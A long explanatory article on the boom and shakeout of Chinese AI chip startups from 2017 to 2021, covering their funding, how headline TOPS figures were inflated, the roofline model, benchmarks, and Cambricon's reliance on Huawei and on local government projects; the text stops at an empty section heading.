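# China's AI chip startup boom and shakeout, 2017–2021

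## Why investors backed dozens of Chinese AI chip startups

Between 2017 and 2021, dozens of Chinese startups raised money to design AI chips, also called AI accelerators. These processors mainly do the arithmetic of neural networks, the programs used for tasks such as face recognition and machine translation. The best known were Cambricon, Horizon Robotics, Enflame, Iluvatar CoreX and Sophon, the AI unit of the bitcoin-mining firm Bitmain. Several companies of this generation soon lost their main customer, their AI team or their original business. Some survivors went public, Cambricon in July 2020 and Enflame only in September 2026.

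### What the startups set out to make

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an answer by passing it through large grids of numbers, multiplying and adding at every step. Fitting those numbers to data is called training. Running the finished network on new inputs is called inference. Each multiplication is simple, but a network needs an enormous number of them, and most can be done at the same time. An ordinary central processor (CPU) is poorly suited to this work because most of its transistors are used for control logic and memory, and few for arithmetic.

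Three kinds of chip do better, and *AI芯片行业研究报告* (2019), an industry survey by the Chinese market research firm iResearch, compares them. A GPU (graphics processing unit) has many arithmetic units working in parallel, originally for drawing images. It is flexible, and Nvidia, the dominant maker, supplies a mature software stack called CUDA (the compilers, libraries and tools that let programs run on the chip), but it is expensive and uses a lot of power. An FPGA (field-programmable gate array) has circuits that engineers can rewire after manufacture. It uses less power than a GPU but is hard to program, and each of its units is weak. An ASIC (application-specific integrated circuit) has permanent circuits for one kind of work. At high volume it is the cheapest and most efficient of the three, but the upfront cost is high, and a chip designed for this year's neural networks may run next year's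 poorly.

Where an AI chip is used matters as much as its type. Cloud chips go into data centres, where nearly all training happens. Edge chips go into equipment near sensors such as cameras, and terminal chips go into devices such as phones. A phone has no room for a separate accelerator, so the AI circuits are built as one block of its main processor.

### From a design to a sale

The startups were fabless, which means they designed chips and paid a foundry, usually TSMC in Taiwan, to make them. Engineers first settle the architecture, describe the circuits in code, test that code and turn it into a physical layout. The company then sends the finished design to the foundry, a step called tape-out. The foundry makes a set of masks, the stencils used to print the circuit onto silicon, and produces the first wafers. Another contractor packages and tests the chips. If the chips miss their targets,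 the company loses the money it spent on them and usually has to pay for new masks. If they work, it can order them in volume and try to sell them.

A chip's profitability depends on how many are sold. iResearch estimated costs for a 60-square-millimetre chip made on a 16-nanometre process, assuming that masks cost $4.8 million and half the chips are usable. Each chip costs about $120 in a run of 100,000, about $30 in a run of a million and about $21 in a run of ten million, because the fixed cost of the masks is spread over more chips. Salaries are extra, and on the same assumptions a hundred engineers working for eighteen months cost RMB 75 million before the first sale. Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *AI Chip Companies Continue to Raise More Capital* (2018) gives much higher figures, with masks at up to $25 million and the design of a 12-nanometre chip at as much as $174 million. Most investors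 wanted ten times their money back, and few markets were large enough to provide that return.

A cheaper route is IP licensing, in which a company sells other firms the right to build its processor design into their chips. The designer collects a fee and then, according to iResearch, a royalty of 1% to 3% of the finished chip's price. The designer doesn't pay for masks, but its income depends on another company's product. Cambricon started this way, licensing its designs for use in Huawei's phones.

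### The five companies

| Company | Founded | Founders' background | First AI market | Main early backers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitmain (Sophon) | 2013; AI chips from 2017 | Zhan Ketuan, chip designer; Wu Jihan, financial analyst | Image and video analysis | Own mining profits; Sinovation Ventures |
| Horizon Robotics | July 2015 | Yu Kai and colleagues from Baidu's AI research | Smart cameras and driver assistance | Intel, SK Hynix, carmakers' funds |
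| Iluvatar CoreX | December 2015 | Li Yunpeng, formerly of Oracle | Cloud GPUs | Centurium Capital |
| Cambricon | March 2016 | Chen Tianshi and Chen Yunji, Chinese Academy of Sciences | Phones, through IP licensing | State funds, Alibaba, Lenovo, iFlytek |
| Enflame | March 2018 | Zhao Lidong and Zhang Yalin, formerly of the US chipmaker AMD | Cloud training | Tencent, ZhenFund |

New America's *China's Efforts to Build the Semiconductors at AI's Core* (2018), a think-tank survey of the field, dates Horizon Robotics' start to 2017, but the company gave July 2015 in its 2024 listing application and is more likely to be right. The information on Iluvatar's backers comes from Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises Iluvatar CoreX on its Hong Kong IPO* (2026), a notice by the law firm that drafted Iluvatar's prospectus.

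Cambricon had the longest research history of these startups. Its founders, two brothers, belonged to a group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the state research body, that began work on a brain-inspired processor in 2008. From 2014 the group published a family of accelerator designs under the name DianNao ("computer"), which won best-paper awards at international conferences. According to iResearch, the first design roughly matched the average performance of a general-purpose GPU while using about a hundredth of the power. The comparison covered only selected workloads, and the chip was a research design rather than a product, but the result helps explain why investors were interested. The academy spun the project out as a company in 2016 and supported it with money and technology.

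Yu Kai started Horizon after the search company Baidu turned down his proposal to make its own AI chip. He had founded Baidu's Institute of Deep Learning in 2013 and suggested the chip two years later. According to MIT Technology Review's *China has never had a real chip industry* (2018), the idea seemed costly and far outside Baidu's expertise, so Yu left to do it alone.

### Why the money came when it did

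The first reason was demand, which was clearest in surveillance. A security camera can produce 20 gigabytes of video a day, and sending all of it to a data centre would overload the network. A chip in or near the camera can pick out faces and vehicles and send only the results. The main buyer was the government, whose "Sharp Eyes" programme aimed to cover all public areas with networked cameras by 2020. According to figures iResearch reprinted, shipments of AI cameras rose from 550,000 in 2017 to 2.76 million in 2018, with 34.6 million forecast for 2022. Phones were a second market. Total phone sales had stopped growing, so manufacturers wanted new features to set their models apart, and shipments of phones with AI functions rose from about 40 million in 2017 to 150 million in 2018.

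The demand was real, but startups had to compete with established companies for it. Huawei already supplied close to 70% of conventional network-camera chips in China, and the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua had begun designing their own AI chips. In phones, Qualcomm, Apple and Huawei were all building their own accelerators, and iResearch thought a newcomer would struggle to survive in that market. Market forecasts tended to leave out this competition, and the two here don't show how much of the market would be open to startups. One that iResearch took from the investment bank CICC had AI chip sales growing from $6.3 billion in 2017 to $59.6 billion in 2022, while the research firm Tractica expected sales to reach $66 billion only by 2025.

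Investors also believed that custom chips offered a way around Nvidia and Intel. For years they had avoided chip startups because the incumbents could crush them. Metz (2018) described venture capitalists who "suddenly" forgot those obstacles once AI turned out to run better on new kinds of chip, and counted at least 45 startups working on such chips as of January 2018. In *Top 30 Players of Chinese Artificial Intelligence Chip Industry*, Wang (2019) argued that American firms had too strong a lead in CPUs and GPUs, so Chinese companies had an opening in ASICs and FPGAs instead. MIT Technology Review went further, saying that with these chips China "won't be playing catch-up".

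The case for challenging Nvidia on price, power and circuit design had some merit. Nvidia's V100, its leading data-centre GPU, sold in China for about RMB 100,000, and cloud companies disliked depending on one supplier. A forecast in iResearch's survey showed GPUs' share of cloud training chips falling from 90% in 2017 to 60% in 2022. But iResearch itself attributed much of Nvidia's dominance to its CUDA software, which had more than 500,000 developers. A startup with a better circuit would still need to persuade those developers to switch. The case also fitted some of the five companies better than others. Iluvatar was building GPUs and Enflame was targeting cloud training, so both were competing with Nvidia where it was strongest.

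State policy supported both the supply of AI chips and the demand for them. The national AI plan of July 2017 stated that China lacked major original results in high-end chips and called for breakthroughs in them. State-backed venture funds then led Cambricon's large 2018 round, while public agencies bought the cameras. Private investors could take this as a promise of later funding rounds and customers, which lowered the risk of investing early.

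In April 2018 the US government barred American companies from selling components to ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecom equipment that had broken a settlement over sales to Iran and North Korea. ZTE had to halt its main operations until the two sides agreed on a $1 billion fine. New America quotes a speech in which Tan Tieniu, a leading scholar at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, concluded from the ban that China needed to control its own core technologies. Chip startups could now argue that a domestic product could be worth buying even if it was worse. But most of these startups relied on TSMC to make their chips, and iResearch noted that three foreign suppliers held over 70% of the market for chip-design software, so a Chinese design did not by itself give China an independent supply.

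The last reason was that investors saw ways to sell their stakes. Venture funds must eventually return cash to their own investors, and the older mainland stock exchanges required a record of profits, which a chip designer might not have for a decade. *Top-tier AI chip companies are sought after*, a 2018 column by Shi in the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr, reported that exits weighed heavily in investors' decisions and that some were counting on takeovers of companies that licensed designs. One such sale came that year, when the American FPGA maker Xilinx bought the Beijing startup DeePhi for a reported $300 million. The STAR Market, a Shanghai technology board that accepts firms not yet in profit, opened in July 2019 and gave investors a second way to sell. The standard warning in Enflame's draft prospectus, *首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市招股说明书* (2026), states that companies on the board have heavy research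 spending, unstable results and a high risk of delisting.

Cambricon's valuation passed $1 billion in August 2017, eight months before the ZTE ban and almost two years before the STAR Market opened. The boom must therefore have started because of demand, the belief in custom chips and state policy, and the ban and the new exchange can only have kept it going.

### Rounds and valuations

| Date | Company | Raised | Valuation |
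|---|---|---|---|
| August 2017 | Cambricon | $100 million | Over $1 billion |
| Late 2017 | Horizon | $101 million | $500–610 million |
| June 2018 | Cambricon | "Hundreds of millions" of dollars | $2.5 billion |
| August 2018 | Bitmain | $440 million | $14.7 billion |
| August 2018 | Enflame | RMB 340 million | $175 million |
| February 2019 (announced) | Horizon | $600 million | $3 billion |
| September 2019 | Iluvatar | Hundreds of millions of yuan | – |
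| From October 2020 | Horizon | $1.57 billion | $5.07 billion |

Cambricon began in 2016 with tens of millions of yuan from investors including the speech-recognition company iFlytek, according to *最值得关注的 10 家 Fabless 半导体初创公司*, a list of startups to watch from the trade magazine 电子工程专辑. Feng reported a $2.5 billion valuation for the company in *AI-Chip Unicorn Wins $2.5 Billion Valuation*, written for the business outlet Caixin. Shi had put the figure at $2 billion in April 2018, perhaps in an early account of the same funding round.

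Horizon's figures conflict more seriously. Burroughs (2019), in *China's Horizon Robotics hits $3b valuation with Series B*, reported a $600 million round led by the Korean memory-chip maker SK Hynix, and Yicai Global reported the same sum in *AI Chip Unicorn Horizon Robotics Gets USD600 Mln in Funding*. In its listing application five years later, Horizon Robotics recorded three Series B share sales totaling $428.6 million, the last at a valuation of $2.84 billion. The first agreements for these sales were made between July and November 2018, and some of the money arrived as late as September 2020. The announced sum was 40% larger than the recorded one, possibly because some of the promised money never arrived.

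Bitmain's $14.7 billion valuation mostly reflected its bitcoin hardware business. The company had revenue of $2.5 billion in 2017, chiefly from mining machines, and held 74.5% of that market. Enflame's $175 million valuation, five months after the company was founded, reflected the value investors placed on its team. iResearch inferred several of its valuations from funding announcements and changes in registered capital, and offered them for reference only.

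Totals for the whole industry are even less reliable. iResearch counted 62 AI chip deals in 2015, 93 in 2016, 109 in 2017 and 144 in 2018. It put their value at RMB 166.6 billion in 2017 and RMB 48.8 billion in 2018. The 2017 figure, about $25 billion, is far too large for startup rounds like those above and probably includes acquisitions or foreign deals. The private equity journal AVCJ found only 54 disclosed deals, worth about $5 billion, across all of Chinese AI in 2018. Company counts also vary. Wang listed 30 with valuations above RMB 100 million, while Joshi, in *China's AI Tiger Roars*, counted more than 50 that had developed AI chips.

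### The argument over a bubble

In June 2019 iResearch placed AI chips near the top of the consultancy Gartner's hype curve, which shows expectations overshooting and then collapsing. It expected a market test within one to two years, as the first products reached buyers and weaker teams ran out of orders. It also reasoned that China had struggled for decades to make competitive CPUs, so if many firms could produce an AI chip quickly, the simpler ones could not be very hard to make. In the same survey, iResearch nevertheless told investors that early positions could pay well, and it profiled Cambricon and Bitmain in a chapter of recommended companies.

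In April 2019, investors spoke to AVCJ about AI companies in general, but their arithmetic also applies to chip startups. Victor Ai of China Everbright estimated that over 75% of Chinese AI companies had annual revenue below RMB 100 million, while more than half were valued above RMB 1 billion. He expected more than 90% to face a survival crisis within two years. Qin Qin of CreditEase avoided companies valued above $500 million, seeing no way to make a fivefold return on them. New America thought only Huawei had enough design talent to compete with the large international firms.

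AVCJ found little fear among investors that the bubble would burst, because most trusted the technology in the long run even if they expected a correction. Aditya Kaul of Tractica made the best case for chips, arguing that computing was moving from data centres into cameras, phones and robots, and that China had both the factories for those devices and an unusual number of startups designing hardware for them. That is a reasonable argument for edge chips, but it gives little reason to back a company selling training chips to data centres.

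Ye Yuan of the venture firm Ceyuan took a position between the two camps, arguing that startups with immature technology were overpriced but those with commercial ability would grow into their valuations in five to ten years. Even those startups could run out of cash first. Ye estimated that a $50 million round, about the size of Enflame's first, paid for two or three years of experiments, so a company that raised that much in 2018 would need customers or new investors by 2020 or 2021. Counterpoint Research's *Shakeout Coming in AI Chip Start-Up Market in 2020* (January 2020) counted more than 80 AI chip startups worldwide and predicted that the shakeout would begin that year.

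## What the chips could do and what their headline figures hid

Startups that would run short of cash by 2020 or 2021 had to win over buyers quickly, and the figure they advertised most was peak TOPS, the trillions of operations per second a chip could do if every arithmetic unit were always busy. A chip has several peaks, because its speed depends on how many bits each number takes up. INT8 and INT4 are whole-number formats of eight and four bits. FP32 and FP16 use 32 and 16 bits and can also hold fractions, and their peaks are usually given in TFLOPS. Training typically needs the wider formats, while inference can often use the narrower ones.

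| Chip | Process | Peak speed | Launched | Shipped in volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia V100 | 12 nm | 120 TFLOPS (FP16) | 2017 | – |
| Nvidia A100 | 7 nm | 312 TFLOPS (FP16); 624 TOPS (INT8) | May 2020 | – |
| Cambricon MLU100 | 16 nm | 32 TOPS (INT8); 128 if it skips zeros | May 2018 | 2019 |
| Cambricon MLU270 | – | 128 TOPS (INT8) | 2019 | 2019 |
| Cambricon MLU220 | 16 nm | 16 TOPS (INT8); 32 (INT4) | Late 2019 | 2021 |
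| Cambricon MLU290 | 7 nm | 512 TOPS (INT8) | 2020 | 2021 |
| Bitmain BM1680 | 28 nm | 2 TFLOPS (FP32) | November 2017 | – |
| Bitmain BM1880 | 28 nm | 1 TOPS (INT8); 2 with Winograd | October 2018 | – |
| Bitmain BM1684 | 12 nm | 17.6 TOPS (INT8) | – | – |
| Horizon Journey 2 | 28 nm | Over 4 TOPS "equivalent" | 2019 | 2019 |
| Horizon Journey 5 | – | 128 TOPS (INT8) | 2021 | – |
| Enflame T10 | – | 20 TFLOPS (FP32) | 2019 | – |
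| Iluvatar BI (TG 100) | 7 nm | 295 TOPS (INT8) | 2021 | 2021 |

Cambricon's shipment years come from its December 2022 reply to the Shanghai Stock Exchange, which had questioned its business before a share sale. Bitmain's figures are from IEEE Spectrum's *Bitcoin's Biggest Tech Player to Release AI Chips and Computers* and Peddie's *Bitmain's AI chips are real—and radioactive*. Zhang Xinyi (2020) covered Journey 2 and the T10 in *AI芯片洗牌 演绎哪些新趋势*, an article for a Chinese trade newspaper. The peaks for Journey 5 and Iluvatar's GPU are from Zhang Weimin (2022), *The evaluation of Artificial Intelligent chips*, a slide deck from a Chinese government think-tank. The MLU270's peak is inferred from HQEW's *首颗7nm AI芯片有多强?*, an article on a components-trading site that put the MLU290's peak at four times the MLU270's.

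### How a peak figure is made

The industry counts a multiply-add, the basic step in a neural network, as two operations, so

peak speed = multiply-add units × 2 × clock rate.

According to TechInsights, Huawei's Ascend 910 has 32 cores, each with 4,096 units that do one FP16 multiply-add per cycle, and it runs at a billion cycles per second. Counting each multiply-add as two operations, that gives 32 × 4,096 × 2 × 1 billion, or 262 trillion operations per second. The official figure is 256 trillion, apparently because someone counted 1,024 as a thousand.

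More units or a faster clock will raise a chip's peak speed. Cambricon built the MLU100 by scaling up the phone processor it licensed to Huawei. A high-performance mode raised the MLU100's clock from 1 to 1.3 GHz and its advertised peak from 128 to 166.4 TOPS, according to WikiChip Fuse's *Cambricon Reaches for the Cloud With a Custom AI Accelerator*. But a company can also advertise a higher number without making the hardware any faster.

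The simplest way to raise a chip's headline figure is to quote a narrower number format. The Ascend 910 can do two INT8 multiply-adds in the time of one in FP16, so its peak doubles from 256 TFLOPS to 512 TOPS. Nvidia lists the A100 at 312 TFLOPS in FP16, 624 TOPS in INT8 and 1,248 TOPS in INT4. HQEW promoted the card for Cambricon's MLU290 at 1,024 TOPS without naming a format. ZOMI Course, a set of lecture slides on AI hardware, lists the chip at 512 TOPS in INT8, so 1,024 is almost certainly the INT4 figure. Cambricon's card would look about three times as fast as the A100 next to the latter's FP16 figure, although its INT4 peak was lower than the A100's 1,248 TOPS.

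Narrower formats can also make a network less accurate. Jiang, Li and Zhan (2019), in *The Pitfall of Evaluating Performance on Emerging AI Accelerators*, ran a dozen image-recognition networks on a data-centre card they called ACC-1. It was very likely an MLU100, since it had the same number of cores and its software tools had the same names as Cambricon's. Switching from FP16 to INT8 lowered GoogleNet's accuracy by 1.4 percentage points and MobileNet's by 1.3, though the loss was negligible for about 60% of the networks. The chip itself ran faster in INT8, but end-to-end processing got slower for two networks, Inception-V3 and SqueezeNet, because the server's CPU couldn't supply images fast enough.

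Another way to raise a peak figure is to count multiplications that the chip skips. Many of a network's weights (the numbers set during training) are zero or close to it, and engineers can "prune" the small ones to zero. Multiplying by zero adds nothing to the result, so a suitable chip can skip that step. Cambricon's *MLU100-D Series Intelligent Processing Card User Manual* (2018) gives the INT8 peak as 32 TOPS without skipping and 128 with it. A network would need zeros in three of every four multiplications to get the full fourfold gain. The manual's revision log records a change to the peak figures in October 2018, five months after the launch.

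By then the 128 figure had spread. Synced (2018) reported it on launch day as "128 TFLOPS", although it was for integer operations. *DLFusion* (2020), a research paper that used the card, listed 4 trillion INT8 operations per second for each of its 32 cores, or 128 trillion in total, and did not mention skipping zeros. A public dataset, *CSV spreadsheets and other material for AI accelerator survey papers*, lists the chip at 64 TFLOPS in FP16, but the manual gives only 16 without skipping zeros. AnandTech's *Cambricon, Makers of Huawei's Kirin NPU IP, Build A Big AI Chip* set the chip's 128 TOPS beside the V100's 120 TFLOPS, although in FP16 with no zeros skipped the chip reaches 16 TFLOPS to the V100's 120.

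Nvidia also quotes higher peak figures for the A100 on networks with a suitable pattern of zeros, but those figures are only double the standard ones, and Nvidia lists both in the same table.

Bitmain's BM1880 is the example of counting work that an algorithm saves. Bitmain sold it as a chip of 1 TOPS, or 2 TOPS "with Winograd". Image networks spend much of their time sliding small filters, usually three pixels by three, across a picture. Reduced to one dimension, a filter with weights g₀, g₁, g₂ moves over four pixels d₀ to d₃ and gives two outputs:

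y₀ = d₀g₀ + d₁g₁ + d₂g₂
y₁ = d₁g₀ + d₂g₁ + d₃g₂

That takes six multiplications. Winograd's method needs four:

m₁ = (d₀ − d₂)g₀
m₂ = (d₁ + d₂)(g₀ + g₁ + g₂)/2
m₃ = (d₂ − d₁)(g₀ − g₁ + g₂)/2
m₄ = (d₁ − d₃)g₂

The outputs are then y₀ = m₁ + m₂ + m₃ and y₁ = m₂ − m₃ − m₄. The sums of weights are the same for every picture, so the software can compute them in advance. In two dimensions the saving applies in both directions, so a three-by-three filter producing a two-by-two block of outputs needs 4 × 4 = 16 multiplications instead of 6 × 6 = 36. The same hardware can therefore do up to 2.25 times as much filtering, which Bitmain rounded down to a doubling.

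The method speeds up those filters, but it requires more additions, and the chip does no more multiplications per second than before. It doesn't speed up layers with one-by-one filters, which make up most of a compact network such as MobileNet. The accelerator dataset lists the BM1880 at 1 TOPS, which is the fairer figure. Horizon's "equivalent" 4 TOPS for Journey 2 also suggests a conversion, but Zhang Xinyi's article doesn't explain it.

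### Memory and the roofline

Even an honest peak assumes that data arrives as fast as the chip can use it. Engineers usually check this with the roofline model, which *InferBench* (2020) credits to Williams and colleagues in 2009:

attainable speed = min(peak, memory bandwidth × operations per byte).

Memory bandwidth is how many bytes per second can move between the memory and the chip. Operations per byte is how much arithmetic a program does on each byte it fetches. If that number is low, the arithmetic units wait for data, and a higher peak arithmetic speed doesn't make the program run faster.

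The MLU100's bandwidth was 102.4 gigabytes per second, and the V100's was 900. A network layer that does 50 operations per byte in FP16 can run at up to 45 trillion operations per second on the V100 (900 billion × 50). INT8 numbers take up half as many bytes, so the same layer does 100 operations per byte on the MLU100 and can run at up to about 10 trillion (102.4 billion × 100). The V100 can run this layer more than four times as fast, although its headline figure was lower.

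| Operations per byte (FP16 / INT8) | V100, FP16 | MLU100, INT8 | MLU100 skipping zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 100 | 45 | 10 | 10 |
| 200 / 400 | 120 | 32 | 41 |
| 700 / 1,400 | 120 | 32 | 128 |

Speeds are in trillions of operations per second. The figures in the last column apply if the chip still has to read the zeros from memory. In that case, the MLU100 reaches its advertised speed of 128 only above 1,250 operations per byte, while the V100 reaches its peak at 133 operations per byte.

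The MLU100 card used at most 75 watts, while the faster version of the V100 used 300, so in the first two rows the two cards do about the same work per watt. Cambricon had made a respectable low-power inference card, but not a rival to the V100, which could also train networks.

Measured speeds usually fall well below the peak on other hardware too. *Pagoda* (2025) ran five networks on an edge accelerator, one input at a time, and memory limited the speed of all five. Even the fastest, the language model BERT, reached less than 10% of the platform's peak. Processing inputs in batches helps, because the chip fetches each weight once and uses it many times, but a camera or a car often can't wait for a batch to fill. The roofline model is still used to judge new designs, and *How to keep pushing ML accelerator performance?* (Verhelst, Benini and Verma, 2025) extended it to compare the latest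 accelerators.

### Shared benchmarks and company claims

A buyer can get around most of these problems by timing real networks. MLPerf, the main international benchmark, sets the networks and the required accuracy; companies run the tests themselves, and the organisers audit the results. The first inference round, in November 2019, produced 595 results from 14 organisations, according to MLCommons, the body that runs it. HPCwire's *MLPerf Releases First Inference Benchmark Results; Nvidia Touts its Showing* (2019) named Alibaba and Huawei among them. For the September 2021 round, insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf Inference v1.1 Results* (2021) listed 20 submitters. Four were Chinese (Alibaba and the hardware makers Inspur, Lenovo and Nettrix), but Cambricon, Horizon, Bitmain, Enflame and Iluvatar were not on the list.

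Iluvatar did enter DAWNBench, an earlier benchmark from Stanford University, using an Nvidia T4 and Nvidia's inference software. Stanford DAWN's *ImageNet Inference* table shows its team classifying an image in 0.58 milliseconds in October 2019, slightly faster than one of Alibaba's entries that month. The result is evidence that Iluvatar had good programmers, but it doesn't measure the performance of Iluvatar's own chip, which did not come out until 2021.

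China had its own benchmark, run by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA). Zhang Weimin's slides describe a round, apparently in 2020, with ten chip tests for seven companies, including Horizon, Cambricon and Bitmain. Enflame and Iluvatar are not on the list. The slides give no scores, so they show that three of the startups allowed outside testing but not how well their chips did. Only six of the 46 chips in one edition of the alliance's buying guide had been through the benchmark, and only two of the 44 in another.

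The startups' absence from MLPerf looks at least partly like a sign of weaker chips, though it also has an innocent explanation. Ian Cutress, in a reader comment under AnandTech's *MLPerf Inference v1.0* (2021), wrote that many makers of custom AI chips had told him their customers cared little about MLPerf because their own networks were too different. A submission also takes engineers away from paying work. Yet the Chinese startup Biren submitted results in September 2022, and Russell (2022), in *Nvidia, Qualcomm Shine in MLPerf Inference; Intel's Sapphire Rapids Makes an Appearance*, also counted the startup Moffett AI in that round. According to Gwennap, in *Hopper, Startups Debut MLPerf Scores*, Biren's BR104 beat Nvidia's A100 on both of the networks it entered, though not the newer H100. A startup that could beat an Nvidia chip on a public test evidently had reason to publish its results.

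The five companies mostly offered their own comparisons instead. Iluvatar claimed that its first GPU had reached "performance parity with mainstream international products" (Cheng, *Iluvatar CoreX becomes first Chinese GPGPU firm to gain HKEX listing approval*, an article published in partnership with the company). Cambricon told the Shanghai exchange that its cloud products had outperformed competing ones in several applications at China Merchants Bank. Neither claim includes the name of a rival chip, a neural network or a measured speed, so outsiders could not check them. The bank's tests may well have been sound, since running a customer's own programs is a better test of a chip than its peak figure.

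### The cost of leaving CUDA

Before its 2020 listing, Cambricon warned investors that customers needed long periods of certification, testing, adaptation and porting before they would buy its cloud cards. Porting means making a program written for one chip work on another. A customer's network is usually written in a framework such as TensorFlow or PyTorch, and the chip company's software must translate each operation into instructions for its own hardware. If the software doesn't support an operation, someone has to write it or run that step on the CPU. Engineers then convert the weights to a narrower number format, check the accuracy, tune the speed and run the system long enough to trust it. Most customers had already done this work for Nvidia cards.

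The 2018 manual for Neuware, Cambricon's software package, listed support for TensorFlow, Caffe, Caffe2, MXNet and ONNX. It did not list PyTorch, which Zhang Xinyi's article included for the later MLU220. Outsiders who tried the hardware found it harder to use than this list suggested. Jiang and Li's team called moving trained networks to such chips "engineering-heavy work". *DLFusion* relied on small test programs to find out how the MLU100 behaved, because Cambricon had not disclosed the chip's internal design. Customers for a new chip had no large developer community like CUDA's, so they depended on the maker's own engineers, and Cambricon had to pay for that support before it knew whether a sale would follow.

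The gap remained in late 2022, when Cambricon told the exchange in a reply that Chinese internet companies were used to running Nvidia's GPUs with CUDA, that switching carried a migration cost, and that Nvidia held over 90% of the cloud market. Cambricon had brought its products into Alibaba and Baidu for image and speech work, but it described no cloud customer relationship as stable and long-term. Most of the internet companies' demand came from search, recommendation, language and speech. The first three relied heavily on transformers, a type of neural network to which Cambricon was still planning to adapt its processor design.

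### Launch dates and shipment dates

A chip's launch date is a poor indicator of when it reached the market, partly because of testing and porting. Of the four Cambricon chips in the table, only the MLU270 shipped in volume in its launch year. The MLU220 had the longest delay. Cambricon launched it in late 2019 and expected large-scale shipments in 2020, but according to its later filing, they began in 2021.

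The delay mattered most for the MLU290, Cambricon's first training chip. Cambricon counts it as a 2020 product, although HQEW dated its first official public appearance to 2021. Nvidia announced the A100 on 14 May 2020, and Cambricon warned investors that the new GPU was much better than the V100 and might hold back sales of the MLU290. By Cambricon's dating, the MLU290 launched in the same year as the A100, but it shipped in volume about a year after the A100's release and four years after the V100's.

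The MLU290's peak INT8 speed was 82% of the A100's. But ZOMI Course lists only integer formats for the chip, and developers normally train networks in floating point, so customers might have had to change how they trained as well as which chip they used. Cambricon's next cloud chip, the MLU370, added the floating-point formats FP16 and FP32 but had half the MLU290's peak INT8 speed. It shipped in volume in 2022.

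## How reliance on one large customer made and broke revenue

Few buyers would try new chips, because porting software to them was expensive and they shipped late, so a single willing customer could supply most of a startup's revenue. Cambricon relied from the beginning on HiSilicon, Huawei's chip-design arm, which provided about 98% of its revenue in 2017 and 2018 and then stopped signing contracts.

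### Huawei's phones

Cambricon released its first processor design, the 1A, in 2016, and Huawei built it into the Kirin 970, the main chip of its Mate 10 phone. The Kirin 980 used the next version, the 1H. Huawei switched to its own design for the Kirin 990 in the second half of 2019. CnTechPost's *IPO prospectus unveils Cambricon's mystery* reports four licence contracts between the two companies, each priced at RMB 19 million to RMB 28 million. According to Lu (2020), in *Cambricon*, three ended in 2018 and the last was due to end in 2019.

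HiSilicon accounted for 98.3% of Cambricon's revenue in 2017 (RMB 7.7 million of 7.8 million), 97.6% in 2018 (RMB 114.3 million of 117.0 million) and 14.3% in 2019 (RMB 63.7 million of 443.9 million). The share fell in 2019 mainly because Cambricon had found other business, but sales to HiSilicon also fell by 44%. After that, HiSilicon paid only royalties from the old contracts, RMB 5.4 million in 2020 and about RMB 145,000 in 2021.

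No other licensee could replace the lost income. The three others in 2019 brought in RMB 5.1 million between them. A phone maker can license a processor block only if it has its own main chip to put the block in, and companies such as vivo and OPPO relied on suppliers like Qualcomm for their main chips. Cambricon had already recorded the design work as a research expense, so almost every yuan of licence income was gross profit, and losing that income reduced gross profit by nearly the same amount.

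### Why Huawei designed its own

Huawei stood to save little on licence fees by designing its own AI processor. Cambricon earned about RMB 191 million from HiSilicon, Huawei's chip unit, between 2017 and 2021. CnTechPost puts shipments of phones with the two Kirin chips at more than 100 million, so the design cost Huawei less than RMB 2 a phone. An in-house team wasn't obviously cheaper. Cambricon had 680 research staff by the end of 2019 and spent RMB 543 million on research that year, though that covered all its products. Saving money is a more convincing motive if one design can serve many products, and HiSilicon was by then also making AI chips for data centres and edge equipment.

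Control of the roadmap is a better explanation. The AI block sits inside the phone's main processor, so a late or unsuitable design from a supplier can delay the whole chip. With its own team, Huawei could decide which operations to speed up and when each version had to be ready. Lu makes a similar point about Apple, which designs its own chips to match them to its products.

Competition probably mattered as well. Cambricon launched its first cloud chip in May 2018, and HiSilicon began releasing its own AI chips the same year. Cambricon warned investors that the two would compete directly in cloud, edge and terminal chips. If Huawei had renewed the licence, it would have been paying a rival and relying on it for part of its best phones.

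When Cambricon applied to list, the Shanghai exchange asked whether HiSilicon had left because Cambricon's designs no longer met its needs. According to CnTechPost, Cambricon answered that HiSilicon had chosen to develop its own processor. That is true, but it doesn't rule out a technical shortfall in Cambricon's designs.

### One project behind two customers

Cambricon's revenue nearly quadrupled in the year Huawei's own design appeared. Two-thirds of that year's revenue came from computing clusters, which are groups of servers fitted with Cambricon's cards and sold with storage, networking and management software.

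| RMB million | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | Jan–Sep 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IP licensing and software | 7.7 | 116.7 | 68.8 | 21.7 | 6.9 | 0.8 |
| Computing clusters | – | – | 296.2 | 325.7 | 455.6 | 11.9 |
| Cloud products | – | – | 78.9 | 86.3 | 80.2 | 207.6 |
| Edge products | – | – | – | 20.8 | 175.2 | 35.0 |
| Total revenue | 7.8 | 117.0 | 443.9 | 458.9 | 721.0 | 264.4 |
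| Largest customer | HiSilicon | HiSilicon | Zhuhai | Nanjing | Kunshan | Unnamed software company |
| Its share of revenue | 98% | 98% | 47% | 58% | 62% | 25% |

The figures from 2019 onwards come from Cambricon's December 2022 reply to the exchange. The table leaves out minor income, so the columns don't add up exactly.

Two local projects made up 97% of Cambricon's 2019 cluster revenue. The commerce bureau of Hengqin, a development zone in Zhuhai, spent RMB 207.1 million, and a company in Xi'an spent RMB 81.1 million. The server maker Sugon bought 81% of the RMB 78.9 million in cloud cards. Sugon was a related company because its main shareholder, an asset-management firm, had founded Cambricon with Chen Tianshi.

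Hengqin and Sugon were buying largely for the same project, since Sugon bought nearly all of its cards for the first phase of the Hengqin computing centre. The two phases supplied 61% of Cambricon's revenue that year. The broker Sinolink Securities, in *从端芯片到云系统的一站式 AI 龙头* (2020), put the first phase at 4,000 MLU100 cards and the part of the second phase delivered in 2019 at 5,200 MLU270 cards.

The Chinese Academy of Sciences paid for the first phase, and its computing institute had signed the cooperation agreement with Hengqin. Cambricon told investors in 2020 that it won the second phase through single-source procurement, but its 2022 reply listed the sale under public tendering. The project is therefore weak evidence that buyers preferred Cambricon's chips to Nvidia's in open competition. It also brought in less than Cambricon had hoped. When Cambricon applied to list, a further RMB 185.7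 million of equipment was on order but waiting for new machine rooms. That sale does not appear among its main cluster customers from 2020 to September 2022, although it would have been the largest or second largest in each period.

### Clusters, cards and an edge chip to 2022

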